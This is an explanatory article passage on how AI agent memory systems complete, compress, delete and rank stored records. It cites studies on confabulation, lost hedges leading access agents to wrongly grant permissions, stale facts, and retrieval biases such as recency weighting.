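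Its published setting for β is 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions in each embedding. With 768 dimensions, β is about 0.036, and the two records in the table would get weights of 0.501 and 0.499. If the embeddings are vectors of length 1, as is common, the best match in the store gets at most 7.5% more weight than the worst, so the new state would be close to an average of everything the agent remembers. Attention normally uses the same constant, but a language model can learn query and key vectors with large magnitudes, which spread the similarities much further apart.

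Bhardwaj did not test the Hopfield search separately, and there is no evidence so far that it helps an agent remember. Without using a language model, the full system scored 70.4% on LoCoMo, while the version with four searches scored 74.8%. Bhardwaj attributes the drop to the difficulty of merging more searches.

Even a well-tuned Hopfield step has a narrow use. Dury notes that it completes one memory and has no paths between memories. It could restore a damaged record about book club but would not lead from that record to the allergy. Its output is also a list of numbers, so a system would normally go back to the stored records to get text for the reader model. Blended memories in today's agents therefore probably come mostly from the language model.

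### When the reader model fills the gap

*From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan et al., 2026) treats pattern completion as a function that brains and language models share but perform by different mechanisms. A person rebuilds an event they experienced, while a language model may produce its answer from statistical associations without retrieving any event.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this kind of rebuilding in people in the early twentieth century. He had them read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, and retell it later. They shortened it and tended to drop or change whatever was unfamiliar, including much of the supernatural content. Bartlett concluded that people largely reconstruct what they remember, using their expectations about how things usually go.

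The wording of a question can add details to a memory too. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident. They asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, and asked others the same question with the verb "hit". A week later, the people who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, although the film showed none.

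A reader model's additions also tend to be typical details, as with the nuts. Rasheed and Kabtoul (2026), in *eMEM*, give the example of a robot that has seen a counter, a sink, a fridge and a kettle in a kitchen and then reports a microwave as well. Bartlett's readers produced similar results, but they had only their own altered memory of the tale, whereas a reader model gets the exact words of the fragment every time and adds to them from its training. Answering a question also doesn't alter the stored record unless the system saves the answer as a new memory. A later search could then find "Tom's daughter is allergic to nuts" with nothing to mark it as a guess.

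### Four kinds of error

In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, presented at ICML in 2026, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya sort memory errors into omission, commission, distortion and confabulation. In an omission, the model admits that it has not found the information. In their usual senses, commission means asserting something that never happened, and distortion means changing something that did. Confabulations occurred even when the right answer was already in the model's context.

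Vectorize, the company behind Hindsight, published a LongMemEval result that looks like a distortion. The question was how many copies of the user's favourite artist's debut album were released worldwide, and the expected answer was 500. The system replied that the user's signed poster from the album was a limited edition of 500 copies. It gave the right number but applied it to the poster instead of the album. The stored fact mentions a "signed poster from their favorite artist's debut album, which is a limited edition", where "which" could refer to the poster or the album.

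To develop their categories, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya ran Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on the 500 questions of LongMemEval. Three people labelled the results, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya argue that better retrieval can reduce omissions but not confabulations, and that reducing confabulations requires a model that keeps more closely to its sources.

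The distinction is useful, but their system answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly, so its errors may differ from those of stronger systems such as Hindsight. An omission can also be correct. According to *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026), the right response to 30 of the 500 questions is to decline to answer.

Stronger models still make mistakes when they have the right evidence, but not always by inventing things. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 LongMemEval questions despite having all the relevant sessions. Two judge models agreed that in 16 of the 36 it had failed to track how a fact had changed. An outdated value is a real memory, so a check for invented details would miss it.

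Researchers use the word "confabulation" in nearly opposite ways. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for false answers that persist across rewordings of the prompt and changes to the sampling settings, and suggests that the cause is missing or inaccessible information. It uses *semantic illusion* for errors that occur even though the information is available. Under these definitions, the invented nut allergy could be a confabulation. If the sesame record had been in the context and the model had still answered "nuts", the error would be a semantic illusion, though Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya would call it a confabulation.

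### A test with partial cues

Rasheed and Kabtoul tested pattern completion directly in eMEM, a memory system for robots. They recorded tours of 20 simulated houses, with descriptions of each view, lists of detected objects and the robot's position. They then asked questions based on partial cues. For example, when an operator says "the mug", the agent has to recover "the blue mug on the kitchen counter at 14:32".

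On 73 such questions, eMEM scored 79.5 out of 100, as graded by a language model. On a subset of 30 questions, Rasheed and Kabtoul compared it with simpler memories that used the same language model:

| Memory | Completion from a partial cue | Identifying the source |
|---|---|---|
| Full eMEM | 90.0 | 83.0 |
| eMEM without keyword search | 85.0 | 47.7 |
| Stream of memories ranked partly by recency | 71.7 | 62.5 |
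| Similarity search with a time filter | 66.7 | 61.4 |

The last column comes from a separate test with 22 questions. With samples this small, the 23-point gap between eMEM and similarity search is about seven questions' worth of credit, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The full system's lead is still plausible because a robot that can search by meaning, place and time has more ways to get from "the mug" to the right observation.

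But eMEM finds an observation that already contains the mug's colour and location, and the language model reads them off rather than rebuilding them from a pattern. Like any search, this can fail when the wording doesn't match. Rasheed and Kabtoul report that "when did I last see the stool?" fails if the robot described the object as "bar seating". The test therefore measures how well an agent finds the rest of a memory, and shows little about what the agent makes up when it can't find it.

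In a test that comes closer to that, they asked whether the robot had seen certain objects, half of which were not in the house. When the object was absent, the agent wrongly said yes about 15.5% of the time, and this rate did not rise over a simulated year. In many of these errors, the agent confused near-synonyms, such as "keys" and "key chain".

### Telling a completed detail from a retrieved one

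Someone can check a retrieved detail against its record, but a detail the model fills in comes from its general knowledge, the wording of the question, or a record about something else. Both read the same, because a language model writes fluently with or without evidence. The wrong answer may even be easier for the model to produce. For a user who is allergic to sesame, it may write "allergic to nuts" because that phrase is more common.

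Correct answers can be guesses too. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents remember their work with users, counts answers that are right but have no support in the retrieved memories. The rate was 27.4% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 7.9% for Kimi-K3 and 4.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such answers raise an agent's score and a user's trust, but they depend on the user being typical. The guess about Tom's daughter would have been right if she had been allergic to nuts.

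Asking the agent again is a weak check, because some false answers persist when the wording and sampling change. If the sesame record is in the context, a developer can learn more by changing "sesame" to "celery" in the record and repeating the question. The agent is using the record if it now warns about celery, but not if it still warns about nuts.

For everyday use, the agent can keep the user's exact words and quote them when it answers. An ordinary program can then check that the quotation occurs in the original conversation, without judging whether it sounds plausible. In the case of Tom's daughter, the agent would have found either the word "sesame" or no text that supported "nuts".

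The quotation has to come from the conversation itself, because the stored record may already contain the mistake. In *MemGuard*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined cases on LoCoMo in which a system answered a question without enough evidence from the conversation. They traced 97.7% of these errors to the writing stage, where unsupported or overgeneralized statements had entered the store. An agent can then cite its memory accurately and still be wrong about what the user said. The *HaluMem* benchmark (2025) therefore tests separately for errors in extracting, updating and answering from memories.

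*Provenance*, a note of where each record came from, helps in a similar way. eMEM labels every observation with its source, so an agent can tell whether it knows about some bread from a description of the scene or from the object detector. Rasheed and Kabtoul argue that this works because the system saves the source when it records the observation instead of inferring it later. The labels are useful only if the search finds the right observation. Without keyword search, the score for identifying sources fell from 83.0 to 47.7, even though every label was still in the store. eMEM also replaces the original text of old observations with a summary, which saves space but removes the wording that a later check would need.

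Exact quotations also don't show what the search left out. In an example from Ha and colleagues, an agent's memory contains a warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, a note that the user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better, and a rule to suggest common painkillers for headaches. The user asks, "I have a headache now. Should I take ibuprofen?" If the search ranks the warning too low, the agent can recommend ibuprofen to someone with asthma and quote the other two records in support.

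## When memories are dropped or rewritten before the search

The asthma warning was still in the store, so a better search could have found it. But no search can find a record that the system has deleted, or restore a word that a language model left out when it wrote the record. Even when the search then returns the best match in the store, the agent reads something other than what the user said.

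### What compression buys

Shorter records take up less of the context window and require less compute to process. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) credits consolidation with making memory more precise and storage more efficient.

Rewriting can also remove errors. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into short facts. In some test conversations, a speaker says that a colleague, Alice, is an admin, and later says that she has lost that status. Both products stored only the current status, and an agent that relied on their records made no mistakes in 16 requests. A raw log would have contained both statements, and the reader model would have had to work out which one was current.

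Kwon (2026) points out in *FACTWASH* that developers tune compression for correct answers, speed and length. A rewrite that keeps the claim does well on all three, even if it drops who made the claim and how sure they were.

### Where "reportedly" disappears

Suppose someone tells a company's assistant, "Alice is reportedly an admin." Alice is actually a viewer, who can read files but not edit them. Weeks later, an agent that controls access has to decide whether to let her edit a file.

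First, a language model extracts standalone facts from the conversation. In Kwon's tests, mem0 turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". The word "reportedly" would most likely disappear at this step. The system may then merge the new fact with a related one, such as a note that Alice handles software releases. The result, "Alice is an admin who handles releases", makes the rumour look as certain as the note about releases.

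Turning the text into an embedding does little further harm. When a hedge was still in the text, Kwon could detect it perfectly from the embedding, even for names the detector had not seen. With the hedge gone from the text, the access agent reads "Alice's clearance is admin" at recall and has no sign that this was ever in doubt.

### How agents acted on the rewritten record

To measure the consequences, Kwon planted ten hedged remarks about Alice and had an agent decide on five requests after each. The agent could grant a request, deny it or pass it to a human. Kwon ran the test with five language models and compared the two products with a store that keeps every message verbatim.

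| | mem0 | LangMem | Verbatim store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks stored as flat facts | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Unauthorized grants when the record carried an "unverified" label | 38% | 37% | 17% |

The result held for all four extraction models Kwon tried in mem0. Each removed the hedge from at least four of five phrasings.

Without the "unverified" label, all five agents that used mem0 granted 72% of the requests, which were all the requests that Alice's false status would have covered. The verbatim store helped only Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made no unauthorized grants and still approved legitimate requests. The other four models still granted 72%, because they ignored the casual hedge in the original message.

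Kwon also put different versions of the claim directly into the prompt. The table shows how often each model granted access it should have refused.

| Memory in the prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
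| Rumor has it Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

So the word "reportedly" can remain in a memory through every rewrite and still have almost no effect on whether a model grants access. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama explained why they had granted access, they treated "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". Sonnet granted access even though it noted in 18 of 19 explanations that nobody had verified the claim.

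When Alice really was an admin but the memory called her a viewer without qualification, all three models that Kwon tested denied every legitimate request, so the agents were not simply inclined to say yes. The problem can also occur without an attacker. In other conversations, the remark about Alice had once been true, but she lost her admin status in a conversation that the memory system never saw. Both products kept the unqualified claim that she was an admin, and the agent granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

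These tests are small and artificial, so they can't show how often this happens in real use. Models may also get better at noticing hedges in the memories they read. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tried, granted only 5% of requests when the memory was worded as hearsay. But even a better model can't notice a hedge that the extraction model has already removed.

### Newer models still lose the source

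Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested the writing step with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a source that cannot speak for the user, such as a third-party report. A system that stores "The user lives in Seattle" in both cases has lost the record of whether the user said so.

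They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims from the weaker source were made to look more authoritative than they were. The remaining combination avoided the error only by storing none of those claims. On average, the systems omitted 74.0% of them, kept 8.2% with the source intact and made 17.8% look more authoritative. About two-thirds of those that were stored had therefore lost their source. Omitting so much is not safe either, since the systems also failed to store 38.5% of the claims that users had made themselves.

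How much this matters depends on what people tell the agent. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon labelled faulty memory records and found that 55% of the faulty records from conversational hearsay had lost a hedge or a source, compared with 7% of those from business email. An assistant that mostly files invoices may rarely have this problem.

### What repeated updating does

An agent that learns from experience may rewrite its notes after every task to keep improving them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this approach on simulated household chores, science experiments, online shopping and everyday apps, and on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids.

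The notes often helped at first. In the shopping tasks, notes from 8 examples raised the success rate from 20% to 64%, but the rate was back at 20% with notes from 128 examples. One saved procedure made the agent keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting that procedure improved the results.

The puzzles show most clearly that the rewriting was at fault. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of them without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. (The abstract says that GPT-5.4 failed on 54%, but according to the results this is roughly the share it still solved.)

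The researchers chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, so some of the drop may be because it got lucky the first time. They also ran the test ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates, a smaller but still serious drop.

Newer models showed the same rise and fall when they had full control over their own notes:

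| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than it had without memory, so repeated updating does not always cancel the benefit.

To find out which part of an update does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change:

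| What an update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw episodes and write no notes | 76.6% |

They call rewriting the most damaging single step, but in their results, seeing the old notes seems to matter at least as much. Banning rewriting and deleting raised the score by 6.8 points, and hiding the old notes from the model raised it by another 20. The model probably carried mistakes from the old notes into new ones. Even with the old notes hidden, it did worse than with raw episodes, so it lost some information when it first summarized them.

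In another version, the agent could keep an episode, delete it or turn it into a general lesson. It filled the space for raw episodes and wrote few lessons. Its accuracy was about double that of an agent that had to write lessons in every round. An agent that could not write lessons did just as well as the one that could choose.

This is a strong argument against rewriting by default, but it doesn't show that a large store of raw episodes would work. The agents in these tests generally saw their whole memory, so they didn't have to search it. Zhang and colleagues concede that raw histories grow without limit and that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction.

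### Deleting a record that another one needs

A system that is short of space can also delete records. *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* shows how the obvious rule, keeping the records most relevant to the current task, can break a chain of records needed to answer a question. In its example, answering whether Alice may delete the encrypted backup takes three records. The relevance figures below are invented for illustration.

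| Record | Relevance to the question | Relevance plus support |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has bundle M | 0.15 | 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17 |
| Bundle M gives clearance N | 0.02 | 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 |
| Clearance N permits deleting the encrypted backup | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The middle record mentions neither Alice nor the backup. If other records in the store score 0.10, the system deletes the middle record first, even though the rule about clearance N is useless without it. The last column shows the proposed repair, in which each record also receives the relevance of any record that directly depends on it.

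The experiment used stores of 20 records, with room for twice as many records as the chain contained. With a simple word-based measure of relevance, the obvious rule kept the whole chain in 1 of 30 runs, and the repair kept it in 27. With embeddings, the obvious rule kept it in 7 runs and the repair in all 30. In the three runs where the repair failed, the lost record was the first in the chain, two steps from the record that resembles the question.

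The experiment made choosing what to delete easier than usual, because the system already had the question and the dependencies between records. A long-term memory often has to delete records before anyone asks the question that needs them. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) audited deletions chosen by how useful each record seemed, and found that between 63.6% and 83.9% of them destroyed evidence that a later question required.

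### Keeping the original and its source

The most direct remedy is to keep the original beside the summary. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can rewrite its notes but not its recorded history, so it can look at an old image again if it doubts what it concluded from it. Anand and colleagues also archive the originals. They ask a language model in three different ways whether a merged record is missing anything important, and merge only if most of the answers are no. An independent audit of 100 merges found no losses, but the active store shrank by only 1.42%, so this much caution loses nearly all the space that merging could save.

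An archived original also doesn't help if nothing leads the agent back to it. Kwon tested Zep, a memory product that builds a graph of facts and keeps the original messages. Zep stored hearsay as unqualified fact for 11 of 12 people, though it did this with "probably an admin" for none of 12. A search can return such a fact without the message that would cast doubt on it.

The record can instead show that a claim is uncertain or disputed. When Kwon instructed the extraction model to preserve hedges, wrong grants after hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on claims that the user had stated with confidence. *H-Mem* (2026) uses a consolidation prompt that requires every merged memory to have at least two source records and to note any conflict between them. *AgentMemGate* (2026) proposes holding back speculative statements until they are resolved.

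A later rewrite can remove the warning, so its format matters. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote the same 60 claims with the source and certainty either in brackets or on labelled lines, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 words or fewer. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30.3% of cases with labels and 14.4% with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Labels helped, but with such a tight word limit the models still lost the doubt about half the time or more. The labels also did badly when two sources disagreed, because the format had only one line for the source.

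The evidence on whether agents obey such labels is mixed. In *Manufactured Confidence*, agents often ignored the label "unverified". In an end-to-end test by Zhan and colleagues, labels assigned automatically by a model cut unauthorized actions from 16.9% to zero, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before. One likely reason is that these labels distinguish what a source may authorize, whereas "unverified" only indicates doubt. For important decisions, checking a second source is better than relying on labels. When Kwon's access agent could check a reliable staff directory, it never granted access wrongly.

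### Storing probabilities

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores several possible conclusions, each with a probability. In the paper's example, an agent's calls to an online service keep timing out. An ordinary memory might record that the service has failed, and the agent would then avoid the service and never find out that it had recovered. Belief Memory also records that the service may be temporarily limiting requests, which gives the agent a reason to try again.

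When new evidence supports a conclusion, its probability p changes as follows:

new p = min(1 − (1 − p) × (1 − Δ), 0.99)

A language model estimates Δ, the strength of the evidence. If p is 0.7 and Δ is 0.5, p becomes 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Another piece of equally strong evidence raises it to 0.925. If the evidence supports a rival conclusion, p drops to 0.25.

This formula treats every piece of evidence as independent. Three colleagues who repeat one rumour about Alice would count as much as three people who had each checked her status. The published settings also start every new conclusion between 0.7 and 0.9, so even a vague rumour would enter the store at 0.7. Liao and colleagues say these values are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that a conclusion has a 70% chance of being right.

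They removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. ALFWorld is the set of simulated household chores that Zhang and colleagues also used.

| Version | LoCoMo, F1 | ALFWorld, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| Probabilities stored but not used in retrieval | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| One fixed conclusion per item | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| No updates to existing items | 20.4 | 40.8% |
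| No new items | 14.5 | 22.6% |

The drop from 42.4 to 22.6 on LoCoMo probably overstates the value of probabilities, because Mem0, which also stores fixed conclusions, scored 35.2 in the same comparison and 41.0 in its own published results. Better support comes from a test in which the researchers planted false conclusions in the agent's memory. Belief Memory corrected nearly twice as many of them as a memory with fixed conclusions did. Neither benchmark was designed to test hearsay, so it is unclear whether the system would handle the remark about Alice well.

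### Revising a memory when the agent recalls it

Neuroscientists have found that recalling a memory can make it temporarily open to change, which they call *reconsolidation*. Song, Wang and colleagues imitate this in a graph of linked records (*Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, 2026). After each answer, a language model adds, strengthens or weakens links between the records that the search returned. This raised accuracy by 2.0 points on LoCoMo and 2.1 points on LongMemEval.

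The method doesn't change the text of the records, so it can't remove a hedge. But a single answer can change a link's weight greatly. Strengthening a link of weight w with confidence c raises the weight to w + (1 − w) × c, so a link of 0.5 rises to 0.9 if the model is 80% confident. If the model has misjudged which records belong together, later searches will tend to repeat the mistake.

*HiMem* (2026) goes further and changes the notes themselves. When the notes can't answer a question but the raw conversations can, the system extracts the missing information and adds it to the notes. This could restore a lost "reportedly", but a language model could also drop the word again in the process. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated rewriting can turn a mild preference into a strong one, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. GPT-4o-mini and Llama dropped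 "reportedly" when they explained their decisions about Alice. If a system saved such an explanation as a correction, the next search would return the rumour as fact, and only the original conversation would show that it had been a rumour.

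## When recall favours some memories over others

Recall is biased when a search consistently favours some kinds of record over others that matter as much or more. A preference for recent records isn't always a bias, since an assistant should prefer a user's new address to the old one.

A search can reasonably be judged against the records that a careful reader would use after reading the whole store. A developer could approximate this standard by giving a strong language model the entire store and a sample of real questions, then noting which records it relies on. If the search finds 90% of the needed records from the past month but only 40% of those more than a year old, it is biased towards recent records. If it finds 60% of both, it is unreliable but not biased by age. Missing an outdated address doesn't count against the search if the careful reader wouldn't have used it either.

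### Recency, importance and relevance

Many systems deliberately favour recent records. The best-known scoring formula comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which placed 25 characters controlled by a language model in a simulated small town:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up) that a language model gives the memory when the system creates it. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of hours since the system last retrieved the memory, so it halves in a little under six days. The system rescales all three quantities to range from 0 to 1 across the stored memories and gives each a weight of 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

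Suppose a user asks, "Which sauce should I make for Maya on Friday?" and the search returns two records. Similarities in the store range from 0 to 0.60, and importance ratings from 1 to 10.

| Record | Last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya stops breathing if she eats peanuts | 60 days ago | 0.00 | (7 − 1) / 9 = 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.60 = 1.00 | 1.67 |
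| Maya liked the tomato sauce | 1 day ago | 0.89 | (2 − 1) / 9 = 0.11 | 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Maya arrives at seven on Friday | 2 hours ago | 0.99 | (2 − 1) / 9 = 0.11 | 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90 | 2.00 |

The allergy ranks first on both importance and relevance but last overall, so the assistant could well suggest a peanut sauce. If recency had a weight of 0.5, the allergy would come first with a score of 1.67, ahead of the other two memories at 1.51 and 1.50.

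Equal weights may have suited the simulated town, where the main run lasted two days. Over 48 hours, the recency score falls only to 0.79 before rescaling. But rescaling sets the score of the least recently retrieved memory to 0, whether that retrieval was two days or two years ago. The importance rating also suits fictional characters better than an assistant's users, because the model is prompted to rate how "poignant" a memory is and might reasonably rate a break-up above a peanut allergy.

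### Short texts, early passages and exact names

A search can be biased even without a bonus for recency. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models on pairs of texts that differed in one respect, with 250 questions per test. The models gave higher scores to shorter texts and to texts with the answer near the start. They also favoured texts that spelled a name as the question did ("Seyhun" rather than "Seyhoun") and texts that repeated the name.

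The researchers then combined several of these biases in pairs of texts. One pair was for the question of who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first text repeats the game's name and mentions its mixed reviews, while the second gives the answer, Ubisoft, among eight unrelated sentences. Across 250 such pairs, eight search models ranked the text with the answer higher only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time. When the researchers added a false answer to the text without the real one, language models that read it did worse than with no text.

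Fayyaz and colleagues designed these pairs to make the models fail, so the percentages don't predict how often an ordinary search would fail. But some memory stores mix short notes with long stretches of conversation. A brief note that names Maya twice could outrank a long conversation in which the user explained her allergy near the end.

The preference for early passages seems to come largely from training data. News articles put the main point first, and in a widely used set of training questions most answers are near the start of the text. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on texts with the answer at the beginning, middle or end. All eight came to favour whichever position they had seen in training.

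Yu and colleagues score how well a model retrieves answers from different positions, and measure this bias as 1 − (lowest score / highest score). ModernBERT-base, one of the eight models, had a bias of 0.433 after training on answers that appeared early and 0.088 after training on an even mix of positions. Its average retrieval quality also rose from 0.466 to 0.516 on a scale from 0 to 1, so reducing the bias need not make retrieval worse.

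Many embedding models in current use still favour text in some positions over others. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, tested ten models and found that most favoured early text, more strongly in longer documents. One, NV-Embed-v2, favoured late text. The simplest protection for an agent is to store short records, because a one-sentence record has no late passage to miss. Keyword search also helps, since it is much less sensitive to position.

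### Outdated records in the results

Similarity search does not favour the current version of a fact over outdated ones. If a store contains a record that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later record that he rides for TotalEnergies, both match a question about his current team roughly equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed. Embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions, and keyword search did so for 59.2%.

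Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%. But the reader model received the top five records, which usually still included an old version. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of two reader models answered correctly.

| Records given to the reader model | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, with dates | GLM-4.6, with dates |
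|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of similarity | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Newer of the top two first | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Old versions overwritten | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

When the records had no dates, the better ranking lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 22.9 points. When Murshed reversed the order of the same records, the loss became a gain of 13.9 points, so the model probably treated the last statement as the newest. Showing the year beside each record solved most of the problem.

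A model can still answer with an obsolete fact when it has been told which record replaces which. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, numbered the records and told each model that a higher number replaces a lower one. For each of 74 questions, they gave the model the current fact and three unrelated statements, then swapped one unrelated statement for the obsolete version of the fact. After the swap, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All of the two models' 50 wrong answers gave the obsolete value.

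Age may not be the only reason the models chose the obsolete fact. In one test item, an early record names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The correct answer in the test is Kyd, but Beaumarchais really wrote the play, so a model that names him may be repeating what it learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using unfamiliar names to separate the two explanations. Both models are small by current standards, and the larger one made far fewer mistakes.

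Retrieving more records lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a history of 455 statements. It fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though that text always included the current fact.

A memory system can correct a fact but keep conclusions drawn from the old version. For example, when a user moves from Boston to Denver, the system might update the city but keep the note "can walk to the Boston office". *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested the effect of such outdated conclusions with 462 questions. Accuracy was 90.7% with the outdated conclusion in memory and 99.6% without it. With an unrelated statement of the same length instead, accuracy was 99.1%, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop.

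Systems often keep outdated records by mistake. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an agent called Hermes kept outdated values after 27% to 47% of revisions. Even a system that marks a fact as outdated can still retrieve it. Graphiti, a graph memory that Murshed tested on 150 facts, correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks. When Murshed changed the search to prefer valid facts, correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

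### When memory is worse than none

An agent can do better with no memory if enough of the records it retrieves are out of date. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of tasks in which the right tool, or the user's preference, changed without notice. An *append-only* memory, which adds records but never removes them, did well until the change. The table shows success rates after the change.

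| Test | No memory | Append-only memory | Contradicted records removed from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Real files and tools | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | 87.2% |

Zhou and colleagues ran these tests with fixed rules instead of a language model. The results therefore show what happens to an agent that follows its records, but a language model might follow them less closely.

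They also give a condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the chance that the search returns an outdated value, η the chance that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit from records that are still correct. Memory is worse than none if

ξ × η > b

If the search returns an outdated value 80% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, outdated records lower the agent's performance by 40 percentage points. Records that are still correct would have to raise it by more than 40 points for memory to help overall.

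Replacing each record with the latest one didn't help in the tool tests, where it also scored 21.0% with simulated tools. This version of memory saved only successes. After the change, the agent kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it seldom had a new success to replace the outdated record.

TEPA, the paper's own system, counts failures too. It estimates a record's reliability as (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), where s is the number of results that supported the record and f is the number that contradicted it. Once a record has at least five results, TEPA stops using it if the estimate falls below 0.3. A record with ten successes would need 25 failures to fall that far, and a record with more successes would need even more. To keep such records from misleading the agent for that long, TEPA also checks recent results separately.

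### How past retrievals affect later ones

An agent's use of its memory can also change what it retrieves later. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that look up similar past cases, use them as examples and store the result as a new case. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path (2,000 tasks), and one classified attacks on a network (1,200 tasks). All three ran on GPT-4o-mini.

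| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases checked against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The more a new task resembled a retrieved case, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*. It helps when the old output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and storing the result adds another wrong example for later searches to find.

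To isolate this effect, the researchers compared each driving agent with a version whose retrieved examples contained the correct paths. The gap widened over time when the agent stored every case or only those a language model approved, and shrank when it stored only cases that passed the strict check. However, few real agents have correct answers to check against. The comparison also doesn't show that having memory was worse than having none, because every agent started with at least 100 examples. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes a related problem in which agents stop checking a tool's results after succeeding with it.

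The *Generative Agents* formula creates a feedback loop because it measures recency from a record's last retrieval, so a record left out of one search is at a greater disadvantage in the next. After the search about sauce, the records about tomato sauce and Friday's arrival return to a recency of 1, while the allergy record stays near 0. If the user asks about Maya every week and the search keeps returning the same two records, their recency never falls below 0.43. Links that grow stronger with use, as in HeLa-Mem, can have the same effect.

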